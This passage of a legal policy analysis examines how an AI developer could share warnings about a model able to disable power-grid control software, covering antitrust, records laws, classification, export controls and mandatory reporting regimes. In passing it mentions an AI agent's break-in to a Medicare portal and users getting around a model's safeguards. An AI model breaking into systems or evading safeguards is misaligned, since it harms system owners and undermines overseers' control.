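The developer may tell the rival laboratory about the flaws and the capability whether or not the Act is in force, though antitrust law makes lawyers cautious about this part of the message. Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a technical warning is not such an agreement. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

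Sharing the launch date is riskier. The Act's antitrust immunity does not cover exchanges about prices, customers or "future competitive planning", and the date of the next model is a clear example of such planning. If the two laboratories then agreed to wait an extra two months before launching, a court might find that they had broken the law, since customers would have to wait longer for a better product.

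Antitrust law may forbid laboratories from agreeing to delay a launch, even for safety reasons, although a joint delay would give a power company the most time to prepare. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The laboratories can still reach a similar result separately. The developer can describe the capability and suggest a test without sharing its launch date, and each company then decides for itself when to launch.

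### Who else could read the warning

Anyone may request CISA's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act doesn't prohibit a developer from sending CISA a report, but lawyers worry that a competitor or an attacker will use it to obtain the report. An exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Unpublished test results should qualify, so the developer should ask for that promise before sending them. Once the developer has published similar results with the model, the exemption is harder to claim, but less confidential information remains to protect.

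The power company's files could be easier to obtain than CISA's if the company is publicly owned. Private utilities have no general duty to open their files to the public, but about 2,000 American communities own their electric utility, and state records laws usually apply to those utilities, with exemptions that vary by state. The 2015 Act overrides state disclosure laws for the information it covers, so its expiry would matter more to a city-owned utility than to CISA.

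An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, gives some protection that does not expire. A company can ask CISA to treat a voluntary submission as protected critical infrastructure information. Officials then cannot release it under records laws or use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, and a federal employee who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The law covers assessments of how well infrastructure would withstand a computer attack. A report on what a model did to the software that controls infrastructure fits that description rather well, perhaps better than it fits the 2015 Act.

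This protection covers only what the developer gives to DHS, not the emails to the rival and the power company. It also limits which officials may read the submission, which could slow CISA when it wants to consult another agency. CISA can still use the information to write an alert for other utilities if it conceals the source.

### Classified results and cleared staff

Classification is one of the few legal obstacles that rule out sharing entirely. A person who passes classified information to somebody without a clearance can go to prison. But a developer's own results start out unclassified, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Information about designing nuclear weapons is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it no matter who produces it.

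The developer could lose some of this freedom by waiting. Suppose the National Security Agency runs its classified benchmark on the model and tells two of the developer's employees with security clearances that the model can disable a certain make of controller. They cannot repeat this to the power company. If the developer has already recorded the same finding from its own tests, it has an unclassified version to send, although it would be wise to check with officials first. The developer therefore has good reason to write the warning before the government's review begins.

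The 2015 Act also requires federal agencies to share what they know with companies promptly, including classified information with people who hold the right clearance. Lawfare describes this as a duty to share, which makes sharing the government's default. The duty has not removed the delays that the players in Cyber Storm complained about. A clearance takes months to get, and the power company's only cleared employee may not be the one who can switch off the controllers.

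Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* summarises the nondisclosure rules in the June 2026 order. These rules could also prevent officials who test the model from sharing what they find. The rules protect the developer, so the developer can presumably waive them. A one-page permission, given in advance, would remove the obstacle by allowing officials to warn the makers and users of affected equipment.

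### Foreign colleagues

The rival laboratory and the power company may both employ foreign nationals. Giving those employees controlled technology could count as an export even inside the US, though the ordinary rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign. A general statement that a model can find flaws in control software is unlikely to be controlled technology. The rules on hacking tools also exempt vulnerability disclosure, which covers technical details a company sends to the people responsible for fixing a flaw.

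Export law can also restrict access to the model itself, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic showed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Other companies may never see these letters, so they cannot learn from them. If the developer received one, it would need a licence to let the rival's foreign engineers try the model. Until then, export law mostly makes lawyers cautious, and the developer can reduce the risk by sending a written description of the capability instead of giving access to the model.

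### Investors and regulators

Regulation FD, the American rule against selective disclosure, restricts publicly traded companies from giving important news early to brokers, fund managers and shareholders who might trade on it. It does not forbid warning an agency, and it generally does not forbid warning a rival or a power company, particularly if they agree to keep the warning confidential. Insider trading is a more realistic worry. An engineer at the power company who read about the 14 flaws might be tempted to sell shares in the company that makes the control software. The developer can ask recipients to keep a list of everyone who reads the message.

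The developer's statements to the government and to investors also have to be consistent. If it tells CISA that the model is dangerous but tells investors that the model has no unusual risks, the investors may later sue it for misleading them. That is a reason to correct the statement to investors, but a nervous executive might prefer to tone down the warning to CISA.

The fear that a regulator will use what it hears is the hardest to remove. Regulators cannot base an enforcement action on information that qualifies under the 2015 Act, but they may use it to help write new cybersecurity rules. A report about a capability might not qualify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes how Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with export controls.

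Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed this. But the department was responding to reports that people could get around the public model's safeguards, and nothing published shows that it based the controls on the preview. Anthropic might have faced them even if it had shown officials nothing. After the episode, the firm advised that cooperating with regulators may work better than fighting them in court.

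### Meetings without the old council

Suppose the developer would rather meet CISA, the rival and several power companies together. When an agency assembles outsiders to advise it as a group, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires a public notice, an open meeting and public records. Few people would discuss unpatched power station software under those conditions. The Act does not cover telephone calls to one company at a time, or group meetings where officials ask for facts without seeking joint advice. Agencies can therefore hold the conversation, but the Act makes them wary of organising regular ones.

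From 2006 the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council provided a legal framework for such meetings. DHS exempted it from the advisory committee law from the start and renewed its charter for two years in September 2024, according to a notice from the federal eRulemaking Program. Six months later the department abolished it. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to industry representatives, their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. This is better evidence than most complaints about legal uncertainty, because the representatives described conversations that had ended, not just ones they feared might end.

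DHS announced a replacement at the end of June 2026, after about 15 months without one. CISA manages the new body, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), and approves its members. It can have councils for single sectors, cross-sector problems, industries that serve several sectors, and regions. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that it will run for an initial two years, which the Secretary of Homeland Security may extend.

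ANCHOR-CI, DHS's replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity, lacks its predecessor's liability protections, which worries industry. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about sensitive vulnerabilities. ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the advisory committee law, as the old council was, though CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* calls the exemption a key difference between the two.

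ANCHOR-CI solves the developer's problem with open meetings but not its worry about lawsuits. It is also unclear which council an AI company would join. The government does not list AI as a critical infrastructure sector, so a council for industries that serve several sectors looks like the best fit. If CISA approved its membership, the developer could meet the power companies' representatives there.

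### What the reporting laws require

Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by making reporting mandatory. A company that must report has less need to justify doing so, and the law can specify in advance who may read the report. California, New York and the European Union already require AI developers to report certain incidents, but they require much less before a model is released.

| Rule | After an incident | Before or at release |
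|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Report without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Notify the European Commission of models above a computing threshold; under the code, submit a report on the model by launch |

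None of these deadlines would start in the developer's case. California defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A successful test fits none of these categories. Even the agent's break-in to the Medicare portal might not qualify, since nobody was hurt. New York's and the EU's deadlines also depend on an incident, which in the EU means harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

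California's summaries of internal risks come closest to an early warning. Large developers must send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and they can cover unreleased models. But they cover the risks of using a model inside the company, so the developer might not mention what an attacker could do with it after launch. They can also arrive late. If the model passed its test the day after a summary was sent, the next summary would be due almost three weeks after launch.

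The European notification comes earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice can arrive well before training ends. But the threshold is based on computing power, so officials learn only that a large model is coming, not whether it could, for example, break into power stations. The code's report on the model does describe such dangers, but if it arrives on launch day, officials have no time to prepare before the release.

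The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will eventually require infrastructure companies, including the power company, to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which the White House has been reviewing since October 1, 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2015 Act supports continual sharing in every direction and can prevent attacks, while CIRCIA produces occasional reports to the government about attacks that have already happened. The Service notes that Congress could also require some sharing under the 2015 Act, for instance by cloud providers.

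### Fuller reports or more careful ones

Mandatory reporting would change the advice a company's lawyer gives. When reporting is voluntary, the lawyer can see several ways a warning might cause trouble and no penalty for silence. California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and a similar duty to report capabilities would make silence the risky choice. It would also make reports less embarrassing, because every competitor would have to file them too, and remove the temptation to leave the sharing to others, which was evidently strong among members of CISA's automated service.

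Data protection in Britain provides some evidence that a legal duty increases reporting. Most organisations had no legal duty to report a breach of personal data until May 2018, when European rules gave them 72 hours to do so. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, received about 3,300 reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 in roughly the first 11 months of the duty.

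The same figures support the argument that duties produce defensive reporting. Only about 17.5% of the cases the office closed in that period required any action by the organisation, and early on the office complained that companies were over-reporting to protect themselves. If the same share of all 14,000 reports required action, the duty brought in 2,450 useful reports. That is more than before, unless at least three-quarters of the earlier 3,300 had required action, which seems unlikely. But the office would also have had to read more than 11,000 reports that required no action.

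American securities regulation had a similar problem. Since December 2023, public companies have had four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is important to investors. Within months, companies were using the form for these disclosures to report incidents they had not found to be important, and in May 2024 an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked them to report those elsewhere. A coordinator for AI capabilities would receive far fewer reports than either regulator, so overload is probably the smaller danger.

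Loss of candour is more serious. An engineer can share half-finished results and guesses in a voluntary call with another engineer, but a lawyer will want to remove both from a document that might lead to a fine. In 2023, after more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with cyberattacks, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported a similar problem. Lawyers often took charge after an attack and discouraged investigators from writing reports, because victims might use them in court. This is good evidence that legal exposure makes people write less down. But the lawyers mainly feared lawsuits, which companies also face when they report voluntarily.

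#### What aviation does

Aviation has the longest experience with both systems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not pilots at other airlines.

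The Federal Aviation Administration set up a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has received more than two million reports. Reporting accidents to the authorities is still mandatory for pilots and airlines.

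In 2001, Denmark's parliament both required air traffic controllers to report safety problems and promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports to the air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Because the duty and the protection were introduced together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the increase suggests that a duty to report doesn't necessarily end candour. NASA's experience suggests that the protection accounted for much of the increase, since American pilots file many reports without being required to.

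AI developers may need a legal duty to report more than pilots do. A pilot who reports a near miss usually risks a career, while a developer risks a delayed launch, and neither immunity from fines nor a promise of confidentiality would make up for a month of lost sales.

The length of the deadline also matters. Suppose the developer in the example had to report its test result, and CISA passed the warning on the same day. With launch ten weeks away, a 72-hour limit would leave the power company 67 days, enough time if it needed 60 to fix its systems. California's 15-day limit would leave it 55 days, so its systems would be exposed for five days after launch. Because 72 hours is too short to write a complete account of a new capability, a short deadline would suit a brief notice that named the affected software and a person to call. Lawyers would have less to edit, and the engineers could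 then discuss the details voluntarily.

A duty to report that is triggered by a test result also gives the developer a reason not to run the test. Laws that require companies to report incidents have less of this problem, because an incident such as a power cut is hard to overlook. A law that requires them to report capabilities would also have to require the tests, and someone outside the company would have to check that the tests were difficult enough to show what the model can do.
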